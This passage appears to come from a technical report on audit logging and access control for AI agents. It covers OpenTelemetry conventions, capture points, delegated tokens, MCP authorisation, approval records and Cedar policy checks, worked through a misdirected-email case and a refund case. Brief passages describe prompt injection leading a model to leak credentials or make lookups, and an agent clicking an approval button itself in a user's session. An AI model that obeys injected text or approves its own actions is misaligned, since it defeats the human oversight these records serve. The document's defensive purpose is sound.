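- Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* records that version 1.42.0 of the general conventions, in June 2026, deprecated the AI definitions there and moved them to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* is now just a notice of the move.
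- Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository labelled them "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.
- Holloran reported on 4 December that everything in the repository still had that label.

So the conventions are usable but not settled. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced the field for the provider's name, and another made the tool's name a required part of each tool span's name. Such changes are manageable for a dashboard, but a company that keeps audit records for five years will have to search records that use different names for the same things. It should keep its libraries at a fixed version and store the version of the conventions with each record. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adapting a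 new agent framework to the conventions also takes substantial engineering time, and describes a trial in which agents do much of that work and engineers review it.

### Where to capture the record

The conventions define what a span contains but not which component should write it, and each possible capture point has its own blind spots.

| Capture point | Text the model received | Tool arguments and results | Actions of programs the agent started | Final effect |
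|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Yes | Yes | Only what the programs print | Only what the target system replied |
| Model gateway | Yes | Second-hand, as text in later model calls | No | No |
| Tool gateway | No | Yes, for calls that pass through it | Only requests that pass through it | Only what the target system replied |
| Operating system | Only if the tool reads traffic outside its encryption | Partly, with the same limit | Yes, on that machine | Local files and processes only |
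| Target system | No | The request it received and its own reply | Only requests that reach it | Yes |

Because each request to a model usually repeats the conversation so far, a model gateway's log can reconstruct most of the run, including the tool results as the harness passed them to the model. It can't confirm that the tools really returned those results. (If the provider stores the conversation and the harness sends only new text, even this reconstruction needs every request in the series.)

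Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a tool gateway that some of them built. It records each call's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. A model call typically takes between one and thirty seconds, so the added delay is a poor reason to go without a gateway. Aegis records the immediate caller and the session, but not the full chain of delegation.

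Comparing the two gateways' logs can also expose errors in the harness. If the tool gateway recorded two customers and the text sent to the model contained only one, the harness dropped the other.

Capture at the operating system level relies on eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a program opening a file. AgentSight, a research tool, uses eBPF to read the traffic between an agent's harness and the model at the point where the harness encrypts or decrypts it. It then matches that text with the processes, files and network connections that follow. The underlying technique is no longer unusual, and in October 2026 OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a general eBPF tool that collects traces and metrics from running Linux applications without changes to their source code.

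This kind of capture suits coding agents best. Suppose an agent calls a tool named "run tests" and one of the tests deletes a directory. The harness records a test run and its printed output, while the kernel's events include the deletion and the process responsible. For the email to Ms Berg, the kernel's events would add little beyond connections to a database, a courier and a mail server. This capture also can't record an agent that runs on a supplier's machines.

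The team often only has to turn on read logging and pass the run identifier with each request to make the target system's log useful. For an agent that can do damage, a sensible minimum is the harness's full record, a tool gateway for important actions, and the target system's log. Operating-system capture is worth adding wherever an agent can run commands.

### Changes inside the harness

Even a complete list of model calls and tool calls can miss a failure that happens between them. In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia of Google published a design that creates a record whenever the harness moves information. They distinguish four stores: the model's working context, the full history of the session, memory that persists between runs, and the outside environment. Eight kinds of transfer connect them: taking in a tool's result, assembling the context, condensing older text ("compaction"),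 writing to memory, merging memories, acting on the environment, rolling back to an earlier state, and delegating to another agent.

Transfers can admit unchecked content, lose information in rewriting, or restore an earlier state incompletely. The paper cites measurements of the last two problems. In one test suite, automatic compaction kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If an employee writes "never quote a home address" at the start of a long session, that rule may therefore be gone an hour later, and the log will contain no error. When memory systems merged entries, 48 of 49 tested combinations of system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far to rely on it. In 25 of 63 audited cases, data from an abandoned attempt stayed in the model server's cache and changed a later decision, even though the text was no longer in the request.

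Each transfer produces one record with six groups of fields:

- the type of transfer, its position in the session, the time and a link to the previous record
- who acted and for whom, under which approval, and how many times the harness has already used that approval
- what went in, with labels for its source, trustworthiness and sensitivity
- what came out, with the same labels
- which checks ran, with their results, and which user constraints were in force
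- for actions and rollbacks, identifiers of the saved states, including the model server's cache where the server exposes it.

Counting the uses of each approval is worthwhile because an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can use the same approval several times. A colleague who approved one email to Ms Berg may have authorised three.

The design was tested on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained planted faults, such as a dropped constraint, a reused approval or an incomplete rollback.

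| Record | Violations detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, mechanical checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the fields that record where content came from reduced tracing from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approval and cache fields reduced it to 65.0%, and removing the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text reduced it to 83.3%.

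These gaps are large, but the test favours the new design because the authors chose faults that largely match fields their format has and the others lack. The experiment is good evidence that a missing field makes a fault invisible, much as Nian and colleagues' proposition predicts. It doesn't show how often such faults occur in working agents, and the authors say live workloads still need testing. The design also relies on an uncompromised harness, and an action that takes an unlogged route still leaves no record, so the design doesn't replace a log from the target system.

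Recording is fast, with a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for most transfers and 82 for compaction, but checking whether a summary preserved the meaning of a constraint requires another model call. The paper suggests adopting the design in stages, starting with actions and approvals, then labels on incoming content, then rewrites, then rollbacks. An agent that answers one email and stops has no compaction or lasting memory to record, so its team could reasonably stop after the second stage. For a coding agent that works for hours, recording rewrites seems well worth the effort.

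### Why a sample fails an audit

With this much to record, teams may want to keep only a sample, as they do with ordinary traces. A sample is enough for performance monitoring. Suppose a company has a million runs a month, 2% of them fail, and it keeps a random 1% of the traces. Those 10,000 traces give the failure rate with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice that something has got worse.

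If the company keeps only 1% of its runs, there is a one in a hundred chance that it kept the run Ms Berg complained about. The next question will be how many other customers received someone else's address. If the true number is 40, there is about a 67% chance that the sample contains none of them, so finding no other such email in the log is little evidence that none was sent.

Smarter sampling only partly helps. Some systems decide whether to keep a span when it starts, which is why OpenTelemetry specifies that programs should supply the operation, provider, model and server address at that moment. None of these predicts a wrongful disclosure. Other systems wait until the trace is complete and keep all the slow or failed ones. A rule that kept every run with a blocked action would have kept the version of the email run logged above, but not the original version, in which no check was triggered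 and every step succeeded.

Storing references in the record and keeping the text elsewhere weakens the objection that logging costs too much. Shah and Kathrotia use 512 bytes per event as an illustration. At that size, the thirteen entries for the email take up less than 7 kilobytes, and a million such runs take up about 7 gigabytes. In their own, much larger example, a million runs a day with a thousand transfers each would produce about half a terabyte daily. The stored text adds to these totals, and screenshots add even more, at hundreds of megabytes or more per thousand transfers. A company can sample the traces that feed its performance dashboards and still send every consequential action to the audit log, as long as it samples after the two streams split.

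### Records that outlive a run

The log of the email run shows that the agent used version 57 of its instructions, but not who wrote that version, what it changed or who allowed it to go live. Those facts belong in a separate record, which may gain only a few entries a week and has to outlast thousands of runs.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes such a record and illustrates it with a bank's mortgage assistant. Months after launch, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a product the bank's underwriters consider unsuitable. Reviewers need to know which model version and prompt templates were live in the channel the customer used, which customers the rollout covered, who approved it and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many companies, these facts are scattered across configuration files,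 deployment logs and email threads.

In the proposed trail, software automatically records events such as completed deployments, rollout changes and changes to the live configuration (which covers prompts, tools and retrieval settings). People record approvals, attestations and risk waivers, which permit a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. Each human entry lists its owner, the reason, what it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents. All events share a few core fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A stricter profile could require an approval before any completed deployment. A small Python library built for the proposal lets compliance staff enter approvals without touching the application's code, though it is presented as a proof of concept and not a full governance platform.

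As Nian and colleagues object, this trail follows the life of a model and leaves out what an agent does at runtime, such as tool calls, retries and delegation. This is hardly a defect if the company also keeps a runtime record and links the two. To link them, each run only needs to store the identifier of its deployment, which can be used to look up the deployment's history in the trail.

In Ms Berg's case, the trail might show that an engineer had shortened the agent's prompt the day before and removed the instruction to ask the employee when a search returned several customers. It might also contain no approval, because the team considered the edit a wording change. Many teams review code changes strictly but let anyone edit a prompt, even though the prompt may determine more of an agent's behaviour than the code does. Teams should record prompt changes in the same trail as software releases,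 with the old and new text attached.

Some changes come from outside the company. A provider may update a model, a tool's owner may change what the tool returns, and a skill's publisher may release a new version. A scheduled job can compare the model version in today's runs with yesterday's and add an event to the trail when they differ. If the provider changes a model without changing its version name, this comparison won't detect the change, and only the provider will have a record of it.

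## Tying each action to an identity and an authorisation

In the fuller log of the email run, the customer lookup and the sent email both appear under the account svc-mail. The harness's record connects that account to employee e-318, but the database's log doesn't. If forty employees and a nightly mailing job all use svc-mail, a database entry at 10:02:14 could belong to any of them. An investigator can match the entry's time against the harness's record, but the database log is then a poor check on the harness, because nobody can tell from the database log alone who was behind the entry.

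When an agent uses an employee's signed-in session, the log records its queries under the employee's ID. This is worse than a shared account, where the entry is visibly incomplete, because an entry under an ID such as e-318 looks complete even if the agent made the query while the employee was at lunch.

### Four ways to give an agent access

Most modern systems control access with tokens. A token is a short piece of data, usually signed, that a program sends with a request to show what it is allowed to do. Under OAuth, the usual standard, an authorisation server issues the tokens, so the program never needs the user's password.

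Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a person. Under impersonation, the program gets a token that makes it indistinguishable from the person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token can identify both. A company can also leave the person out and give the agent an account, either shared or its own. The same lookup then leaves one of four entries in the database's log:

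| What the agent uses | Entry in the database's log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's credential | `user=e-318 read 20417, 33950` | Whether the employee or an agent made the query |
| A shared service account | `user=svc-mail read 20417, 33950` | Which program made it, and for whom |
| The agent's own identity | `user=mail-agent read 20417, 33950` | For whom the agent made it |
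| A delegated token | `user=e-318 actor=mail-agent read 20417, 33950` | Which run it belongs to |

The choice also determines what the agent can reach. With the employee's credential, it can open everything the employee can open, even if the task concerns only one customer. A service account that serves everyone needs everyone's permissions combined, so a junior employee may obtain through the agent a record they could not open directly. With a delegated token, the database can check that both the employee and the agent may read the record. An identity without a user suits an agent that no person starts, such as one that checks stock every night. For work that a person requests, the delegated token is the best of the four.

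Delegation requires the agent to have an identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, would give each agent exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://company.example/mail-agent`, and a short-lived credential cryptographically bound to it. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern because they convey no identity and work for anyone who has a copy. It also forbids giving the model access to credentials, since hidden instructions in a web page could cause it to disclose them. A credential in the model's context would also end up in every log that stores the context.

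Three hundred simultaneous runs of the mail agent would all share the agent's identifier, so the target system still needs the run identifier with each request to tell them apart.

### Passing authority from one program to the next

Suppose the mail agent doesn't query the database itself. It asks a second agent, which specialises in customer records, and that agent calls a lookup tool, which queries the database. Token exchange can carry the employee's identity all the way:

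1. The employee signs in, and the mail agent's harness receives a token with e-318 as its subject, the person whose authority the agent will use.
2. The harness sends the authorisation server two tokens: the employee's (`subject_token`) and one that proves the mail agent's own identity (`actor_token`). It also states which system it wants to call and what it wants to do there. The server checks all this against its policy and issues a new token for the records agent, with e-318 as the subject and the mail agent as the actor.
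3. The records agent exchanges that token, together with proof of its own identity, for one that the lookup tool will accept. The records agent is now the current actor, and the mail agent moves one level down.
4. The lookup tool makes the same exchange before it calls the database.

The main contents of the final token look like this, with the most recent actor outermost:

```
{
  "sub": "e-318",
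  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-tool",
    "act": {
      "sub": "records-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "mail-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

If the database copies these fields into its log, an investigator can trace the query back to the employee without opening the harness's record.

Under the standard, the database may base its decision on the subject, the current actor and the token's other top-level fields, but must treat the earlier actors in the chain as "informational only". A rule such as "no home addresses for requests that came through the mail agent" therefore can't rely on the entries for earlier actors, which exist mainly for people who read the record later.

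Each exchange is also a one-time event. If the company disables the employee's account at noon, a token issued at 11:59 may keep working until it expires, because the standard doesn't require that revoking one token also revoke the tokens exchanged for it. One example in Jones uses a token that lasts one minute, which would limit the delay to that minute.

### Where the chain breaks

The chain can break at the first exchange. If the harness sends the employee's token without proof of its own identity, the agent impersonates the employee and does not appear in any later log. Even when the harness sends both, the authorisation server might not issue a token that contains both.

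Many companies infer the agent from the `client_id`, the identifier under which an application is registered with the authorisation server. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that this fails because one registration can serve several agents. If a mail agent and a refund agent run in the same application, both have the same `client_id`. The draft proposes a uniform way to describe the actor, including a label for whether it is an AI agent, a service or something else.

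The link between an employee and an action probably breaks most often at the last step, the database lookup. Many older databases accept only an account name and a password, so the lookup tool signs in with its own account and the employee's identity is missing from the log where it matters most. A partial remedy is to label the database session with the employee and run identifier, which many databases allow, but the label is only as trustworthy as the tool that writes it.

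Delegation between companies causes further problems because existing tokens suit a single trust domain (roughly, one organisation's identity system) and a small number of steps, as Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*. The nested actors are also weaker evidence than they look, because the server that issues the newest token copies the earlier actors from the previous one, and McGuinness warns that it hasn't authenticated them itself. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose that each actor sign its own step, so that an auditor can later verify who took part. However, somebody has to keep the signed proofs, and under the draft the auditor has to piece the branches together if an agent asks two others for help at the same time.

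Some contributors to an action never hold a token. In an example from Nian and colleagues, Agent A hands a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party skill that calls an outside service, and the log contains only Agent B's call. Token exchange could add Agent A to the log, but generally not the skill, because it runs under Agent B's identity. The harness therefore has to log which skill and version it loaded.

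An unbroken chain still shows only whose authority the agent used. If a customer's email contained hidden instructions that caused the lookup, the token would still have e-318 as its subject. Nian and colleagues regard the problem of finding who caused an outcome across several agents as largely unsolved. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an audit has to link the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the execution, which ordinary audit records tend to capture as isolated events.

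According to June 2026 minutes from a working group at the IETF (2026), the body that standardises OAuth, a participant used the AI model Claude to search for drafts on agents and delegation. The search found 32 from the previous six months, including seven on the mechanics of delegation. By September another group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues under a new name. Adoption is an early stage of standardisation, so a company building today should rely on the subject and actor fields from the 2020 standard and expect the rest to change.

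### What the Model Context Protocol covers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client on the agent's side calls them. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe finds that the latest release (28 July 2026) is a real improvement in access control but that the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. The specification largely supports this.

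Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Servers that offer it over the web should follow OAuth. Servers that run as local programs, connected directly to the client, take their credentials from the environment. On an engineer's laptop, those credentials could easily be the engineer's personal key, and the target system's log would then record the engineer as the actor.

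For web servers, the client must state which server it wants a token for. The server must check that the authorisation server issued the token for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if a server forwards the client's token to another system, that system's log may attribute the request to the wrong identity. A server therefore needs a separate token to call a database. The protocol's core text doesn't list token exchange among the standards it builds on, so the server's developer decides whether that token identifies both the employee and the agent.

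Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) documents the keys under which a client can send OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers. The proposal behind the change fixes their format for programs that send them but does not require any program to do so. Support varies between the official libraries. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby library passes the keys through and leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system. Version 2 of the Python library propagates them by itself, according to Strands Agents, an agent framework. A server can therefore comply with the protocol without appearing in the company's traces.

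Several other changes in the release affect anyone who reads the records:

- The protocol no longer has sessions or a session identifier, so an investigator can't use one to group the calls of a run.
- If a connection breaks before the response arrives, the client must send the call again under a new request number. The first call may already have taken effect, and a refund that went through twice would look like two unrelated requests.
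- Clients should identify themselves in each request, but they supply the name themselves, and it proves nothing.
- Web requests must carry the tool's name in a header. This helps a gateway to log and control calls, but one that reads only headers will miss the arguments.
- The protocol's logging feature, which carried messages from server to client, is on its way out. New servers should use OpenTelemetry or the standard error output.

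Losing the logging feature matters little, since it was a diagnostic tool, not an audit log. It is also debatable whether a protocol should define audit records at all. HTTP doesn't, and companies have audited web services for decades. The practical risk is that a team assumes its records are in order because its tools use MCP.

### Identity products and NIST's project

The improvement Duraphe praises is an optional extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. It lets the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff sign-in, decide which employees may use which MCP servers. The employee signs in once, and the client then asks the identity provider for a signed statement, which Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* paraphrases as "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". If company policy allows it, the provider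 issues the statement, and the client exchanges it for an access token from the MCP server's authorisation server.

This gives the company a central record of access decisions, but not of the calls that follow. The statement identifies the client application, but not necessarily the agent inside it. McGuinness notes in *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens* that the format doesn't require a standard description of the actor, so information about delegation may be lost at this step. According to the extension's page, revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately. That is probably true for new tokens, but a token that another company's server has already issued may keep working until it expires.

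The extension also removes the consent screens because administrators approve the connections, so users don't have to consent to each one, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. To find out who authorised a connection, an investigator must therefore check the administrator's policy as it stood on the day the connection was made. The company should keep old versions of this policy in the same trail as its prompt changes.

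Commercial support is recent. According to *EMA readiness*, a developer's blog post, the extension became stable on 18 June 2026. The post lists Okta as the first identity provider, Claude and Microsoft's VS Code as the first clients, and servers from seven companies. A Model Context Protocol interest group is still collecting reports on which products work together, because the flow is useful only if the identity provider, client and server all support it. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, a Microsoft vice president describes the company's Foundry platform as centralising governance, identity and observability. A buyer can test this claim in an afternoon by running each of two agents for each of two employees in one client, then checking whether all four combinations are distinguishable in the target system's log.

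NIST does not yet have finished guidance on agent identity that a company could adopt or a contract could cite. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should last or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026) still calls the project to demonstrate these techniques "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session on 10 November.

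### Approval as a record

A person's approval is also an authorisation, and companies often log it as a single field, `approved=true`. A useful record shows who approved the action, what they saw, and whether the agent then did what that person had approved.

The approver's identity should come from the sign-in system, not from a name that the harness fills in. This is hard to ensure. Under MCP, a server that needs confirmation in the middle of a call returns a request for input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The server's log proves that the client sent a "yes", but not that a person gave it. An agent that controls a browser in the employee's own session could click the button itself, and the log would record the employee as the approver. For serious actions, the company can require confirmation on a device that the agent can't reach, for example with a fingerprint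 check on the employee's phone.

To show what the approver saw, the record needs the content of the screen and anything the screen shortened or left out. In a related case, MCP's security guidance requires a client to show the exact command, with its arguments and without truncation, before it installs a local server with one click. If the approver sees only a summary, such as "Send Ms Berg an update on her order", the approval covers the summary and is weak evidence that they approved the text of the email.

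The harness can automatically check that the email being sent matches the one the person approved. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content changes, from the recipient, body and attachments on the approval screen. The email tool computes the same hash just before sending and refuses to send if the two differ. If both hashes are in the log, an auditor can confirm the match. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining evidence of the user's consent with the delegation chain, but this draft is as provisional as the others.

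None of this proves that anyone reviewed the email. A logged click shows only that a person or a program pressed a button in a signed-in session. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, e-205 could have read about 34 words of draft B in the 8.5 seconds available, with no time left to consider them.

Patterns across many approvals are better evidence of review than a single approval. If a reviewer approved all 600 requests in a month, with a median time of three seconds, the company has little real review. A high approval rate could just mean that the agent works well, so it matters more how long the approvals took and whether the reviewer opened the underlying records. Slow approvals don't prove much either, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

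A detailed record can also protect the approver. In the email run, the record shows what e-205's screen left out, which points to a flaw in the screen's design rather than carelessness by e-205. If the log had contained only `approved=true`, the company would probably have blamed e-205 and left the screen as it was.

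## Checking actions against written policy

In the fuller log of the email run, rule mail-7 stopped the agent's first draft because it contained another customer's number. A program checks this rule before the email goes out, so it applies whatever the model outputs. The company could instead have added a line such as "Never mention another customer's number" to the agent's standing instructions, and the model would probably have followed it most of the time. But that line would be part of the same context as the customer's email and the tool results, and the model may overlook it or follow a contradictory instruction hidden in a web page.

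Many security rules for AI agents exist only as instructions to the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that harnesses load into an agent's context, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Someone who reads such a file during an audit could easily mistake an instruction for an enforced safeguard.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that companies should treat the model as untrusted and put the check where its output becomes a tool call. Checks written into each tool are also more reliable than prompts, but they are scattered across many programs and hard to audit. AWS sells a central checkpoint, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the reasoning doesn't depend on its product. Instructions are still useful, because a model that has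 the rule in its context will make fewer calls that the check would block.

### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing rules in a language that a program can evaluate and managing them like software, with versions, reviews and tests. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine that evaluates many kinds of rules, all written in the Rego language. Cedar, an open-source language developed by AWS, covers only authorisation. It has no loops or stored state, so each evaluation finishes quickly and other software can analyse the rules mathematically.

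In March 2026 AWS released *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which applies Cedar rules at a gateway between agents and their tools. The gateway denies everything by default. A `permit` rule opens an exception, and a `forbid` rule overrides any permit. A refund would pass through such a gateway like this:

1. The model outputs a tool call for a refund of 740 euros, and the gateway holds it.
2. The gateway builds a request that contains the caller, the tool, the arguments and any other facts the rules need. These facts are the request's attributes.
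3. The policy engine evaluates the rules and returns a decision, usually allow or deny. Some engines can also return "ask a person".
4. The gateway passes the call to the refund tool or refuses it, and logs the decision.

Attributes used in a policy check deserve less trust when the model supplies them. In an AWS example about discounts, the customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't change, but the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. A refund rule should therefore take the approver's name from the approval system, not from a tool argument.

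The log entry should let a later reader repeat the evaluation. Oathpost, a policy checkpoint that Shaw (2026) tests in *No Decision Without a Record*, stores the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links the entry to the request. For a blocked refund, the entry might look like this:

```
tool=process_refund  refund=R-882  amount=740.00 EUR
requester=e-318 (from sign-in)  approver=e-318 (from approval system)
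policy=refunds  version=12
approval-exists: pass   approver-is-someone-else: fail
decision=DENY   effective_decision=DENY
```

The version number is only useful if the company keeps the text of version 12.

The last line has two decisions because Oathpost can run a role in an observing mode, which records what the rules would have decided but lets every call through. If the rules would have blocked a call, its entry has `decision=DENY` and `effective_decision=ALLOW`. An auditor who looked only at the first field would count refunds as blocked even though customers had received them.

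A company must also choose what happens when the policy engine doesn't answer. A system that fails closed refuses the call, and one that fails open lets it run. Unless an administrator changes the setting, Oathpost fails open, even for roles that enforce their rules, and writes a marker that the call ran without a decision. An action can also be checked correctly but leave no log entry. Shaw notes that OPA holds its decision logs in memory, uploads them periodically and drops the oldest when the buffer is full.

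### One refund rule, three logs

Suppose the company's written rule is: "A refund above 500 euros needs prior approval by someone other than the requester." Turning it into code raises questions that the sentence leaves open. Let the requester be the employee who asked the agent for the refund, and let an approval cover one refund and one amount. To test the rule, a program then needs:

- the fact that a refund took place, and its identifier
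- the amount and currency
- the requester
- the approval's result, and the refund and amount it covered
- the approver
- the order of the approval and the payment.

Here are three short logs, each for a refund of 740 euros:

```
Log A
1  requested  R-881  740 EUR  requester=e-318
2  approval   R-881  740 EUR  result=yes  approver=e-205
3  paid       R-881  740 EUR

Log B
1  requested  R-882  740 EUR  requester=e-318
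2  approval   R-882  740 EUR  result=yes  approver=e-318
3  paid       R-882  740 EUR

Log C
1  requested  R-883  740 EUR  requester=e-318
2  approval   R-883  740 EUR  result=yes
3  paid       R-883  740 EUR
```

Log A complies, because e-205 approved the right refund for the right amount before the payment. Log B violates the rule, because the requester approved their own refund. Log C is undecidable, because the approver could have been e-205 or e-318.

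The verdict on log B assumes that no suitable approval is missing from the log. The verdict on log A doesn't need this assumption, because one suitable approval is enough to prove compliance. If a second approval of R-882 by e-205 exists only in an email thread, log B appears to show a violation even though none occurred. Likewise, a log with no approval entry proves a violation only if every approval is reliably logged.

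Log C is an instance of Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields, which they state formally. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields it requires, and S the set of steps in the run that could help to decide it, with at least one such step. If some field f in F is not recoverable from the log for any step in S, then

π(log) = ⊥

where ⊥ means "undecidable". The proof takes two lines. A verdict requires that the fields recovered from all relevant steps, taken together, include every field in F. The field f is not among them, so there is no verdict. For the refund rule, f is the approver. The company could add every prompt, model output and token count to log C, and a million further refunds with `result=yes`, without getting any closer to a verdict on R-883.

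Which fields are required depends partly on the case. If R-883 had been a refund of 300 euros, log C would comply without an approver, because the rule requires one only above 500. The proposition also doesn't hold in reverse. If the log named the approver of R-881 but not of R-883, it would contain the field, but R-883 would still be undecidable.

Still, the proposition gives a team a sensible order of work, with the rules written first and the log's fields derived from them. The team can then measure, before an incident, the share of its rules for which the log is enough to determine compliance.

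The same rule can also run before the payment. In simplified Cedar, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.cents <= 50000 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when {
  context has approval &&
  context.approval.refund == context.input.refund &&
  context.approval.cents == context.input.cents &&
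  context.approval.approver != context.requester
};
```

The approval system supplies `context.approval` only if a person has approved the payment. The code doesn't compare times, because an approval that exists when the check runs must have come before the payment. An auditor working from the log can't assume that order and needs to know when each event happened relative to the other.

### What 8.3 milliseconds covers

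Nian and colleagues cite the speed of the tool gateway Aegis to show that checking actions before execution with tamper-evident records is practical. Aegis extracts all text from a call's arguments, scans it for 22 patterns typical of attacks, and validates the arguments against the company's policies. In *AEGIS* (2026), Yuan, Su and Zhao sent 1,000 consecutive calls through a local deployment and timed the extraction, the web request to the gateway, the classification and the policy evaluation. Together, these steps added a median of 8.3 ms per call, and less than 14.7 ms for 95% of the calls.

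The figure leaves out several things that a company would notice in production:

- **Human review.** When Aegis refers a call to a person, the agent stops, checks for an answer every two seconds and waits up to five minutes.
- **Distance and load.** The deployment was local and the calls were consecutive, so the test doesn't show the delay across a network or with hundreds of agents calling at once.
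- **The record.** Aegis signs each record and links it to the previous one, but neither step is in the list of what the test timed. The test also doesn't establish the cost of waiting until the record is safely on disk.
- **Lookups.** The refund rule needs an approval from another system, which takes longer than scanning text that the gateway already has.

Shaw measured response times for Oathpost, which stores each decision durably before it answers. At 30 requests per second on a laptop, the median response took 32 ms and the slowest 1% took more than 245 ms. At low load, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. The two systems ran on different machines and do different work, so durable storage doesn't explain the whole gap between 8 and 32 ms. Either delay is small compared with a model call, but a company with very heavy traffic should test at its own peak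 load.

### Testing the policy itself

A policy engine will enforce a badly written rule as faithfully as a good one. The quickest defence is a set of unit tests, each pairing a made-up request with the expected decision:

| Request | Expected decision |
|---|---|
| 500.00 euros, no approval | Allow |
| 500.01 euros, no approval | Deny |
| 740 euros, approved by a colleague | Allow |
| 740 euros, approved by the requester | Deny |
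| 740 euros, approval covers 470 | Deny |
| 740 euros, second payment on the same approval | Deny |

The Cedar code above passes the first five tests but fails the last, because nothing in it records that somebody has already used the approval. Tests at the exact limit are worth the small effort because they catch mistakes like one in AWS's guide, *Understanding Cedar policies*. A sample requirement there limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy implements it as `amount < 500`, which would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

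Some policy errors can be caught without test cases. *Policy create and update* describes how AWS's platform compares a new rule with the list of available tools and rejects any rule that names a nonexistent tool. Without this check, a `forbid` rule with a misspelt tool name would never apply.

Formal analysis goes further by translating the rules into mathematical formulas and reasoning about all possible requests. In one AWS example, the company's Cedar analyser finds a rule that applies only to customers who are both gold and platinum members, so it can never allow anything. In another, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but a second forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers. The permission has no effect because `forbid` overrides `permit`.

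The analyser can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. This loosens the policy, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. A tired reviewer could easily approve the edit because the extra condition looks stricter. But formal analysis can't show whether a consistent rule, such as the one with the `< 500` slip, matches what management wanted.

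A team can test a new rule by replaying past requests against it and examining every decision that would change. Replay depends on the same fields as an audit. When the researchers cited by Shah and Kathrotia replayed agent logs that lacked approvals and timestamps, rules about the order of events could do little more than flag risky types of action. Replay also can't show how an agent would have reacted to a block, and a reworded second attempt may be more interesting than the first.

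After replay, a team can test the rule on live traffic without enforcing it, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes. The platform evaluates the rule on each request and counts how often it would have changed the actual decision. If the count stays at zero over a representative period, enforcing the rule shouldn't disrupt current traffic. Otherwise, someone should review the affected requests before the rule is enforced.

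The count can be misleading when a team tests several rules together, because the platform evaluates each trial rule against the active rules but not against the other trial rules. Suppose one trial rule permits refunds to a new group of customers and another forbids some of those refunds. The `forbid` rule shows no changed decisions during the trial, because the active policy already denies all refunds to that group. Once the team enforces both rules, the `forbid` rule starts blocking some of the refunds that the other rule permits.

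AWS uses the name `LOG_ONLY` for two settings, one on an individual rule and one on the link between the policy engine and the gateway. If the link is set to `LOG_ONLY`, the gateway blocks nothing, even when rules are marked active. An investigator therefore needs to know what both settings were on the day of the incident.

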